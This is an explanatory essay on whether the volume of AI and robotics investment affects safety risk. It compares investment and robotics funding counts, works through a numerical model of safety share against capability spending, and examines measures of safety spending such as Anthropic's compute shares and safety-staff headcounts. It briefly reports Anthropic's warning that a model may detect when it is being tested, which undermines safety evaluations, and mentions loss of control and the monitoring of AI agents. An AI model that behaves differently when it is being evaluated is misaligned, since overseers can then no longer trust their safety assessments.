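# Does the Amount Invested in AI and Robotics Affect Safety Risk?

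## The question and the ways money could affect safety

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics is the money that shareholders, lenders and companies put into the firms that build AI models and robots, and into the chips, data centres and power supplies those firms need. *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) covers AI but not robotics. It is not obvious that we can learn anything about safety from the total invested, though people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some find sums this large alarming because they think the money drives companies to build dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe. Others are reassured because a rich industry can afford engineers and testing.

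*Investment volume* is the total money put into AI or robotics companies and their infrastructure in a given period. Much of it is *capital expenditure*, which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Investment figures in headlines often include *spending commitments*, which are contracts to buy something in future years. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. *Safety spending* is money, staff time or compute used to make systems less likely to cause harm, or to test whether they would, and the *safety share* is that spending as a fraction of some stated total. *Capability research* aims to make models more capable rather than safer. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

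"Safety risk" also covers two different things, and the same investment could easily lower one while raising the other. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, for instance if people lose control of an advanced AI system or if someone uses one to build a biological weapon. Ordinary harm is what deployed systems do to people a few at a time, such as when a robot crushes a hand or a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Ordinary harm leaves victims, bills and statistics, so companies can learn from it and courts can make them pay for it. Neither would be possible after a large enough catastrophe.

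### Cause, sign and means

The amount invested might be a *cause* of risk. If so, less money would have meant weaker models, later models, or fewer companies building them, and the risk would have been different as a result. The case for limiting or encouraging investment for the sake of safety depends on this claim.

Investment might instead be a sign of what investors expect AI to do. People who spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips presumably think the chips will do a lot of valuable work. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, the economist Jessica Wachter described working backwards from the investment data to the productivity that would justify the investment, and added that the firms could be mistaken. If danger grows with capability, heavy investment is indirect evidence of danger. But investors care about outcomes in which someone collects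 the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. An investor choosing between the two can ignore that outcome, so we can't infer from the choice how likely the investor thinks it is.

Or the total might measure the industry's *means*, what it could afford to spend on safety. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and still held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company with that much cash can hardly claim to lack money for safety, but it also has other obligations. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* put its commitments to rent chips and servers at no less than $417 billion since late 2025, which it must pay whatever happens to the business. In a draft of its prospectus, the document a company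 files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that safety research competes with model development for compute and skilled researchers as well as for money, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

### How more money could raise risk

Investment affects safety most directly through capability research. It pays for compute and researchers, which produce stronger models sooner and leave less time to test each model before the next one. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that once AI models build their own successors, new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

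Investment also funds competitors. A developer with no close competitors can spend an extra month on tests and lose a month's revenue, but one with five close competitors may lose its customers. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives describe a choice between slowing down and falling behind, or pressing ahead and perhaps losing control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf called a race for market share and investor cash a recipe for the worst outcomes. Still, a larger total need not mean more competitors, because investors can put it all into one company.

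Wider deployment mainly increases ordinary harm. If the rate of harm per user stays the same, ten times as many users means ten times as much harm. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the effects of regular chatbot use on mental health are not yet fully understood and that the risks to children may be particularly acute, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. With machines, the harm can be physical. Goldman Sachs expects the next wave of AI investment to go into factories, mines, utilities and oil rigs (Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026)), where a faulty machine can injure someone.

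Investment could also affect safety by creating pressure for returns. Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an Axios report, that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. Frontier developers will have to make a profit on that investment, which means outpacing competitors. Critics cited by Mills therefore think the rewards for speed will always outweigh the rewards for caution.

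The $7 trillion figure is less certain than it sounds. It comes from Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), which puts spending on compute, data centres and power alone at roughly $7.6 trillion for the six years from 2026 through 2031. The paper starts with Wall Street's estimates of data-centre sales at the chipmaker Nvidia, assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on compute, and calculates how many buildings and how much power those chips would need. It describes the result as a scenario framework and "not a forecast of future spending". The total can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If chips stay useful for six years instead of four, companies replace them less often, and spending can fall by hundreds of billions of dollars with no loss of computing capacity.

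Frontier developers also don't have to earn all of this money back themselves. Large US cloud companies build much of the computing capacity and rent it out. Goldman Sachs cited analysts' estimates that these companies would spend about $800 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. But the rental contracts pass the pressure to earn the money back on to developers, which is why Anthropic's commitments matter here.

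The argument depends on the claim that profit requires outpacing competitors, which has decent evidence behind it. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter, according to Yeni Şafak, and The Indian Express reported that the company told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This fast turnover shows pressure to release, but it doesn't show what customers are paying for, since a new model can be safer than the one it replaces. If the claim is right, the $7 trillion adds less to the argument than it seems to, because two companies with $7 billion at stake could face the same choice.

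### How more money could lower it

Safety work costs money, and a larger industry can pay for more of it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that doom-laden talk scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objected that he did not explain how more money would do that. The objection seems fair, because more investment helps in this way only if someone spends part of it on safety, and a bigger total does not guarantee that.

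Customers may also pay for reliability. Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, asked at Stanford whether safety and revenue conflict, replied that it is "really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*). Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). This is plausible for faults that a customer notices, such as a model deleting the wrong files, but much less clear for other faults. A bank, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a model that a stranger cannot use to make a pathogen. Even the developer may not know how safe its model is. Anthropic's draft prospectus says that a model may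 detect when it is being tested, and calls this a "significant limitation" on the company's safety assessments.

Finally, a valuable company has more to lose from an accident. Huang has said that Nvidia's value would suffer if people deployed AI unsafely (Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*). That gives Nvidia a motive to prevent accidents, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and any further damage falls on other people. Insurance would normally help, because an insurer covering that damage would charge careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, CBS News reported. Fear of loss should therefore do more to prevent ordinary harm than catastrophe.

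### The main positions

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI's future. He told Mills that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled and that people who work on scaling it "are doing something wrong". His group's written proposal is narrower. It recommends a deal among the major powers and a verified slowdown, in which several companies scale "slowly and safely" towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "instead of racing each other in secrecy" (Axios' *First look* (2026)). So he objects mostly to the race. He also wants the top companies to stop putting their computing power into model improvement. That advice is about how to use compute, so it would apply at almost any level of investment. He sees the matter as urgent because he thinks superintelligence is probably only a few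 years away (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026)).

Anthropic holds that competition can reward safety, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company at the front, where its example counts most, speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. Anthropic's conduct could be read as part of either race. It called for an industry slowdown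 in September 2026 and ten days later released what it called its most powerful model yet (The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*).

Another view is that risk depends mainly on how the money is divided between safety and other work, and little on the total. This view has no clear leader, but one might infer it from the way safety teams and model builders compete for the same chips. It is hard to apply in practice because the safety share depends on which total it is measured against. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of its compute for AI research and development, but 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research.

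Huang is the most prominent person to argue that the risk is small and the investment beneficial. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) collected his statements that there is a "0% chance" that 2030 brings the end of the world, that governments should regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical harm, and that AI can become safer as it advances, as cars did. He does not dismiss safeguards, and Nvidia now sells a system for containing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). He has an obvious interest, since more AI growth means more chip sales, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted, though that does not make him wrong. The car comparison fits ordinary harm well, because engineers learned from thousands of crashes, but it fits catastrophe badly, because there would be no such series of catastrophes to learn from. Huang and Kokotajlo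 disagree first about the size of the danger, and only then about money.

### A worked example: share, amount and time

Suppose an industry spends 100 a year, 5% of it on safety. Its spending then rises to 1,000 a year, while the safety share falls to 3%. Suppose also that the rest goes to capability research, and that models become dangerous once total spending on that research reaches 1,000.

| | Before | After |
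|---|---|---|
| Total spending per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safety share | 5% | 3% |
| Safety spending per year | 5 | 30 |
| Capability spending per year | 95 | 970 |
| Years until models become dangerous | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Safety spending accumulated by then | 52.6 | 30.9 |

If risk depends on the *amount*, the industry has become safer. For example, safety might require a fixed set of tests that costs 25 a year, which the industry could not afford before but now can.

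If risk depends on safety's *share* of spending, risk has increased, because capability spending has risen from 19 to about 32 units for each unit of safety spending. The share would matter if every new capability needed its own safeguards, since the amount of safety work needed would then grow along with capability research.

Both answers also depend on when models become dangerous. If total yearly spending is *I*, the safety share is *s*, and models become dangerous once cumulative capability spending reaches *K*, that point arrives after *K* / ((1 − *s*) × *I*) years. Yearly safety spending is *s* × *I*, so safety spending by then totals *K* × *s* / (1 − *s*). This total depends on the safety share but not on *I*. At the same safety share, a tenfold increase in investment therefore pays for no additional safety work before models become dangerous, because that point arrives in a tenth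 of the time.

That result depends on capability research speeding up in proportion to its budget, which may not happen. If the rate of progress instead grows with the square root of spending, the richer industry reaches the danger point after about 3.3 years, having spent about 99 on safety, nearly twice the old figure. The extra investment then appears to improve safety again. But if some of the safety work takes, say, four years however many people do it, the richer industry will reach the danger point before that work is done, whatever it spends, while the old industry would have finished in time.

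Ordinary harm needs a different calculation, because it depends on how many people use the product. If better safety work cut the rate of harm per use by two thirds while use grew tenfold, total harm would more than triple even though each user would be safer.

Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow capability gains so that prevention can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangerous behaviour of later models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, the value of extra time depends on how capable the models are, and the ten slow years in the example may help less than they seem to, because researchers would spend most of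 them studying weak models.

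## How much is invested in AI and robotics

Published totals for AI investment in 2025 range from $145 billion to $582 billion, mostly because the publishers counted different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the largest total, $581.7 billion in corporate investment, more than double the 2024 figure. The data firm Quid supplied the numbers, which combine private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and sales of shares to the public. Private funding rounds came to $344.7 billion, which is a better guide to what AI companies received.

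Most of the difference between the two figures is $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders, so the sale itself doesn't give that company more chips or researchers. A startup that raised $1 billion and was sold for $5 billion in the same year would add $6 billion to the total, but it would receive only $1 billion to spend.

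The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts only venture capital, which is money that funds put into young private companies in exchange for shares. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI firms received $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital worldwide. It uses records from the data firm Preqin and identifies AI firms partly by searching for keywords in company descriptions. The narrower definition probably explains why its total is lower than Stanford's private figure. The OECD's total was almost the same in 2021, at $257.3 billion, while Stanford's private figure rose from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $344.7 billion in 2025. Whether risk has risen with investment since 2021 therefore depends partly on which measure of investment is used.

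The consultancy McKinsey counted $145 billion of investment in "AI infrastructure and model architectures" in 2025 and projects about $769 billion for 2026, according to The Tribune (2026). The projection doubles the nearly $384 billion invested in the first half of the year. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $217 billion in that half, which was 43% of all startup funding worldwide, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom* (2026). If McKinsey's first-half total includes those rounds, as the name of its category suggests, they make up more than half of it, and the projection assumes that investors will put in similar sums again by December.

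The publishers' estimates are closer when they cover roughly the same firms. Stanford's largest category, at $143.2 billion, is AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, which is close to McKinsey's $145 billion. The OECD reports $109.3 billion for IT infrastructure and hosting, which includes model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral. Category labels can still mislead. The OECD reports only $35.3 billion for "generative AI" in 2025, less than the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced that March, while Stanford reports $170.9 billion. Stanford's largest category also combines governance with model building, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

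### What the totals leave out and count twice

These funding totals leave out what a large company spends on its own projects. Software Strategies Blog (2026) collected the latest capital expenditure plans and estimates for the five largest US spenders:

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $200–220 billion (an estimate; the company gave no full-year figure) |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
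| Microsoft | $175–190 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion |
| Oracle | $50–70 billion (fiscal year 2027) |

The total is $750 billion to $830 billion, compared with about $413 billion in 2025. McKinsey's $769 billion measures a different kind of investment. *AI shifts from novelty to necessity*, which covers the 2025 edition of the same McKinsey survey, describes the measure as equity investment, meaning money exchanged for shares. Growth in capital expenditure overstates growth in computing capacity. Microsoft's management said that about $25 billion of its planned spending reflects higher component prices, so roughly a seventh of the budget buys no additional compute.

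Government money is largely missing too. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, but its total for private investment includes none of that money. The OECD cites research suggesting that businesses and governments in the European Union may have invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023. The method is experimental, but that would be about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital that year, so the totals could omit more investment than they include.

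Adding capital expenditure to the funding totals would count a lot of money more than once. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on renting computing capacity, and the cloud company spends the rent on Nvidia chips. The same $10 billion would be counted as funding, as compute spending and as capital expenditure, for an apparent total of $30 billion. But Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as sales, and only $10 billion worth of new chips has been bought.

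People call this *circular financing*, and some real deals resemble it. In September 2026 Nvidia was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, The Tribune reported. Borrowing can inflate the figures in a similar way. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, launched an $11 billion bond offering to help pay for a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, so a tally that counts both bonds and share purchases would record $21 billion. The published totals aren't detailed enough for readers to subtract the overlap.

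Circular financing also makes investment a weaker sign of how capable AI will become. A pension fund buys shares in a developer because it expects the developer to succeed, but a chipmaker that buys them may partly be paying for its own sales in the next quarter.

### Why counts of robotics funding disagree

Robotics receives much less investment than AI, but estimates of the amount vary even more. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted $7.8 billion of private investment in robotics. Crunchbase counted $15 billion, according to vc.ru's *Глобальные инвестиции в стартапы из сферы робототехники с начала 2026 года достигли* (2026). *State of Robotics* (2026), by the investment firm F-Prime, gives $20.4 billion. The data firm PitchBook counted $28.7 billion, according to Head Topics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* (2026). The highest figure, about $35 billion, comes from Keay's *Robotics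 Funding Rounds by Month* (2026).

The counts for 2026 differ just as much. StartupCafe's *1,4 miliarde dolari, finanțare pentru firma germană Neura Robotics, care face roboți* (2026) cites CNBC's report of a count by Dealroom, another data firm. AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026) covers a wider category, "physical AI", which includes autonomous vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation as well as robotics.

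| Count | Period in 2026 | Total | Includes Waymo ($16 billion)? | Includes Anduril ($5 billion)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | to June | $18.8 billion | No | No |
| PitchBook | January–June | $33.4 billion | Probably not | Yes |
| AsiaAI.FYI | January–June | $47.4 billion | Probably | Unclear |
| F-Prime | to September | $50.7 billion | Yes | Probably |
| Dealroom | to June | $55.8 billion | Unclear | Unclear |

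Two companies, Waymo and Anduril, account for much of the disagreement. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16 billion early in 2026, almost four fifths of what F-Prime counted for the whole industry in 2025. F-Prime treats autonomous vehicles as robots. Crunchbase evidently does not, since the largest round in its count, according to vc.ru, was $1.75 billion for Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats. Crunchbase evidently also left out Anduril, a defence company that raised $5 billion in May. PitchBook's robotics count includes Anduril, but a table of large startups from PitchBook (2026) lists Waymo under autonomous cars, not robotics.

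Adding Waymo and Anduril to Crunchbase's $18.8 billion brings the total to $39.8 billion. If Dealroom counted both companies, they account for $21 billion of the $37 billion gap between Crunchbase's and Dealroom's figures. The other $16 billion remains unexplained because StartupCafe doesn't define Dealroom's figure.

The counts also differ in geography and timing. F-Prime covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel, while Crunchbase includes Chinese companies such as Shihang Intelligent, which makes marine robots and raised $1 billion in June. F-Prime's 2026 count also covers three more months than the others. Without Waymo, it would be $34.7 billion, close to PitchBook's figure for the first half.

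Sources can place the same company in different industries. S&P Global (2026) counts Saronic's boats as autonomous vehicles, while Crunchbase counts them as robots. ION Analytics (2026) includes both acquisitions and funding in its total of $24.2 billion for North American physical AI in the first quarter of 2026. Waymo accounts for about two thirds of that total.

These boundaries matter for safety because the machines are dangerous in different ways. A robotaxi can hit a pedestrian and a warehouse robot can injure a worker, while some military robots are designed to hurt people. F-Prime found that investment in defence robotics rose from under $1 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2025, nearly a third of its total. A total that doubles because of Waymo and a few defence companies is weak evidence about the risk to factory workers.

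### Money raised, money spent and money promised

Companies don't always receive the sums they announce. In June 2026, the German robot maker Neura Robotics announced a round of "up to" $1.4 billion, but it will receive the full amount only if it meets performance targets (Tech Times, *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion*, 2026). vc.ru's summary of the Crunchbase data lists the whole $1.4 billion as raised.

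Companies may also take years to spend the money they do receive. F-Prime counted $8.4 billion of investment in autonomous vehicles in 2024 and $0.9 billion in 2025, when companies were still spending money they had already raised. This nearly 90% fall in funding therefore did not mean a similar fall in activity.

Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) illustrates these differences. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held more than $130 billion of it. If we ignore borrowing, it had spent at most about $11 billion of investors' money, less than a tenth, and customers had paid for the rest of its spending. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion in venture capital by the same date. The company may have raised the remaining $17 billion or so in other forms. The IPO in November raised about $81 billion more, according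 to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion, about three times the $141 billion it had raised by June. The commitments are also about 60 times its 2025 compute spending, which was $6.8 billion according to figures Stanford HAI took from the research group Epoch AI. A writer could truthfully use any of these three amounts as the size of Anthropic as an investment in AI, depending on the point they wanted to make. The filing gives no equivalent dollar figure for safety.

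In September 2025, OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for five years of computing capacity, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, compared with the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025. The headline figure for Stargate, a data-centre venture between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, was $500 billion, but the partners planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

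A commitment puts pressure on a company as soon as it signs, but no one can train a model on the promised capacity until the data centre is built.

### Which spending could change the risk

For catastrophic risk, the most important part of the total is probably the compute used for capability research, which is a small share. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025, or 4% of Stanford's corporate investment total for that year. Only some of this went to research, and OpenAI split its spending roughly evenly between research and running models for customers. The figure for the whole industry is higher, because these numbers leave out Google and other developers, as well as researchers' salaries. Even so, total investment could change a lot while spending on capability research barely changes, and the reverse is also possible.

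The cloud companies' capital expenditure matters more than this small share suggests. Developers can use many of the same chips to train models or serve customers, so a data centre built for chatbots can later be used for capability research. Capital expenditure therefore sets a rough upper limit on how much research developers can do, and they decide how close to get to it. Counting chips would measure this limit better than counting dollars, since a rise in component prices increases spending without making any model more capable.

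Competition is harder to judge from total investment. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but most of them are far from the frontier. The OECD found that the five largest venture deals accounted for about a quarter of the money. Another $50 billion for OpenAI would probably affect competition more than the same amount spread over a thousand startups.

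Ordinary harm depends largely on how many systems are in use, and investment is a poor measure of that. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* (2026). It expects installations to grow by 9% in 2026. Venture funding for robotics grew far faster, with PitchBook's count for the first half of 2026 already above its total for all of 2025. Funding and robot use can grow at different rates because factories mostly buy robots out of their own budgets, which venture counts exclude. Today's accidents involve machines that companies paid for years ago. The new investment may affect safety more later, if companies like Neura, which wants to produce millions of robots by 2030, get them working among people.

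The rest of the total has much less to do with safety. The price of an acquisition hardly matters, though the acquisition itself might remove a competitor or give a less careful company control of a model. If a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the money counts only once, for the chips. Anthropic's $130 billion had not paid for anything that raised or lowered the risk while it was unspent.

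## How much is spent on safety

Nobody knows how much the AI industry spends on safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft prospectus to risks, but did not disclose what it spends on safety research. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs, but not to list safety separately. The available estimates therefore cover only parts of safety spending, such as one company's compute in one week or the staff of four companies. We can't simply add these estimates because they use different units and some cover the same people.

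### Why a safety budget is hard to define

The size of a company's safety budget depends on what the company counts as safety spending, and a lot of work makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach a model both to refuse a request for a poison recipe and to write clearer emails. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on this training and $20 million on research that only improves safety. It could correctly report a safety budget of $20 million if it leaves the training out, $70 million if it counts half the training cost, or $120 million if it counts all of it.

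The best rule for classifying research depends on the purpose of the count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. Companies would then be tempted to relabel that research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as harmless. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their compute for safety.

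*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a similarly strict test, which counts any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That makes sense for limiting the speed of AI development, but it would understate how much safety work a company does. For instance, the $100 million of training in the example above would not count as safety spending.

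Safeguards on products already in use are also hard to classify. Developers run classifiers (models that check conversations for misuse) and monitor their own AI agents. This work costs money and prevents harm, so it is safety spending, but it isn't research. It can also be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

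In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example of a disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers and 19% to serve customers. If all the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of all compute, 8% of all compute if it includes classifiers, or about 6% of research compute. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error in such disclosures to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% used for safety research in their example. An audit good enough to verify a slowdown might therefore be too imprecise to verify a safety share.

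### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far in September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work included alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). Within the research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

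When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, so the company calls its figures conservative, The Indian Express reported. This rule is still looser than Dean and Larsen's. A project that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability could presumably count as safety work at Anthropic, while Dean and Larsen would count it as capability research. Two companies could therefore do identical work and report different shares. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for these measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

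Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. These percentages cover only the compute used for research and development, and Anthropic also uses a great deal of compute to serve customers. The word "monitoring" is misleading because the category included research on alignment and interpretability.

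The two percentages imply that AI agents used at most about half of the research compute, because otherwise 12% of their part would have been more than 6% of the whole. They also imply that the safety share of the remaining research was below 6%. If agents used a quarter of the compute, for instance, the safety share of the rest was 4%. The share may be lower there because the largest training runs, which aim to make models more capable, fall mostly outside the agents' part. Another possible reason is that safety researchers hand more of their work to agents than other researchers do. We can't tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

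Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can check which chips ran which jobs much more easily than what a researcher thinks about. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one.

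Compute is a poor measure of effort on safety, because a company could double its safety staff and barely change the share of its compute that goes to safety. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, and that some of it depends more on human expertise. Ten people who read transcripts of a model's behaviour for signs of deception may need only a few chips, while a team of the same size training the next model may need tens of thousands.

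A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety. If it starts a training run that needs another 50 units, its safety share drops from 6% to 4% until the run ends, even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which should show whether July was typical.

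### Counting people instead

Staff numbers partly avoid this problem, because a safety researcher counts as one person however few chips they use. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint republished, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which had declined to provide staff numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, about 3.4% of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

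Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, including security and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis, as well as aligning models with human values. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who report software faults for a reward. The count could therefore be too high in some places, but it could also be too low, because the firm would miss anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety.

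OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but declined to give their own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. If each of the other 10,600 or so employees at the four companies spent 5% of their time on safety, that would add the equivalent of about 530 full-time staff, more than doubling the count. The companies have not shown that this is happening, though only they could do so.

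The total of 11,000 also includes employees who do not develop models, so the safety share of research staff could be much higher than 3.4%. The figures go out of date quickly, too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff is 2.2% of that number, but the count is from March or earlier, and Anthropic has probably hired more safety staff since.

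### Researchers, grants and governments outside the companies

Many safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that organisations doing technical AI safety research employed the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in 2025, more than the 484 an earlier model predicted. The estimate includes some company staff, so it overlaps with Glass.ai's.

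The two counts differ widely for the companies they both cover. The 2025 analysis gives 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's figures leave 254 people for those two companies and xAI combined, so xAI would need about 200 safety staff for the counts to match. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the difference, but different definitions probably explain more. The 2025 analysis counts teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimates their size partly from the research they publish. Someone who secures a company's servers or designs protections for teenage users could be in Glass.ai's count but not in the 2025 analysis.

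Counting all the staff at a broad research centre can overstate how many people work on AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 full-time staff. A member of the centre who commented on the analysis thought that perhaps a quarter of their work was specifically relevant to governing the most powerful AI.

Philanthropic grants pay for many of the safety researchers outside companies. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the field's largest funders, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. That was one round of grants, not the funder's yearly budget. By comparison, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, or about $40 million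 every two days.

Governments pay for safety work too, including testing models before release. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI found that the United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and European governments about $3.7 billion. These totals don't show how much went to safety, because they cover AI of every kind and would include a contract for software that sorts tax returns.

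Another measure is the share of AI research articles that concern safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, reported in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2024) that this share was about 2%. The measure covers far more of the world than the company figures do, but it misses companies' unpublished research. It also counts a paper that cost $5,000 the same as one that cost $5 million.

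| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Safety share | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all AI research (July 2026) | Compute for safety work | Compute for AI research and development | 6% | Staff time; safeguards for customers; other weeks |
| Anthropic, research by AI agents (July 2026) | Compute for safety work by agents | Compute for research by agents | 12% | The same, and all research that agents did not carry out |
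| Glass.ai (March 2026) | 373 safety staff | More than 11,000 employees at four companies | 3.4% | Part-time safety work; staff without informative profiles; compute |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 604 full-time-equivalent technical staff | None | None | Staff who do some safety work; compute |
| Emerging Technology Observatory (2024) | Articles on AI safety | All AI research articles | 2% | Unpublished company research; cost of each study |
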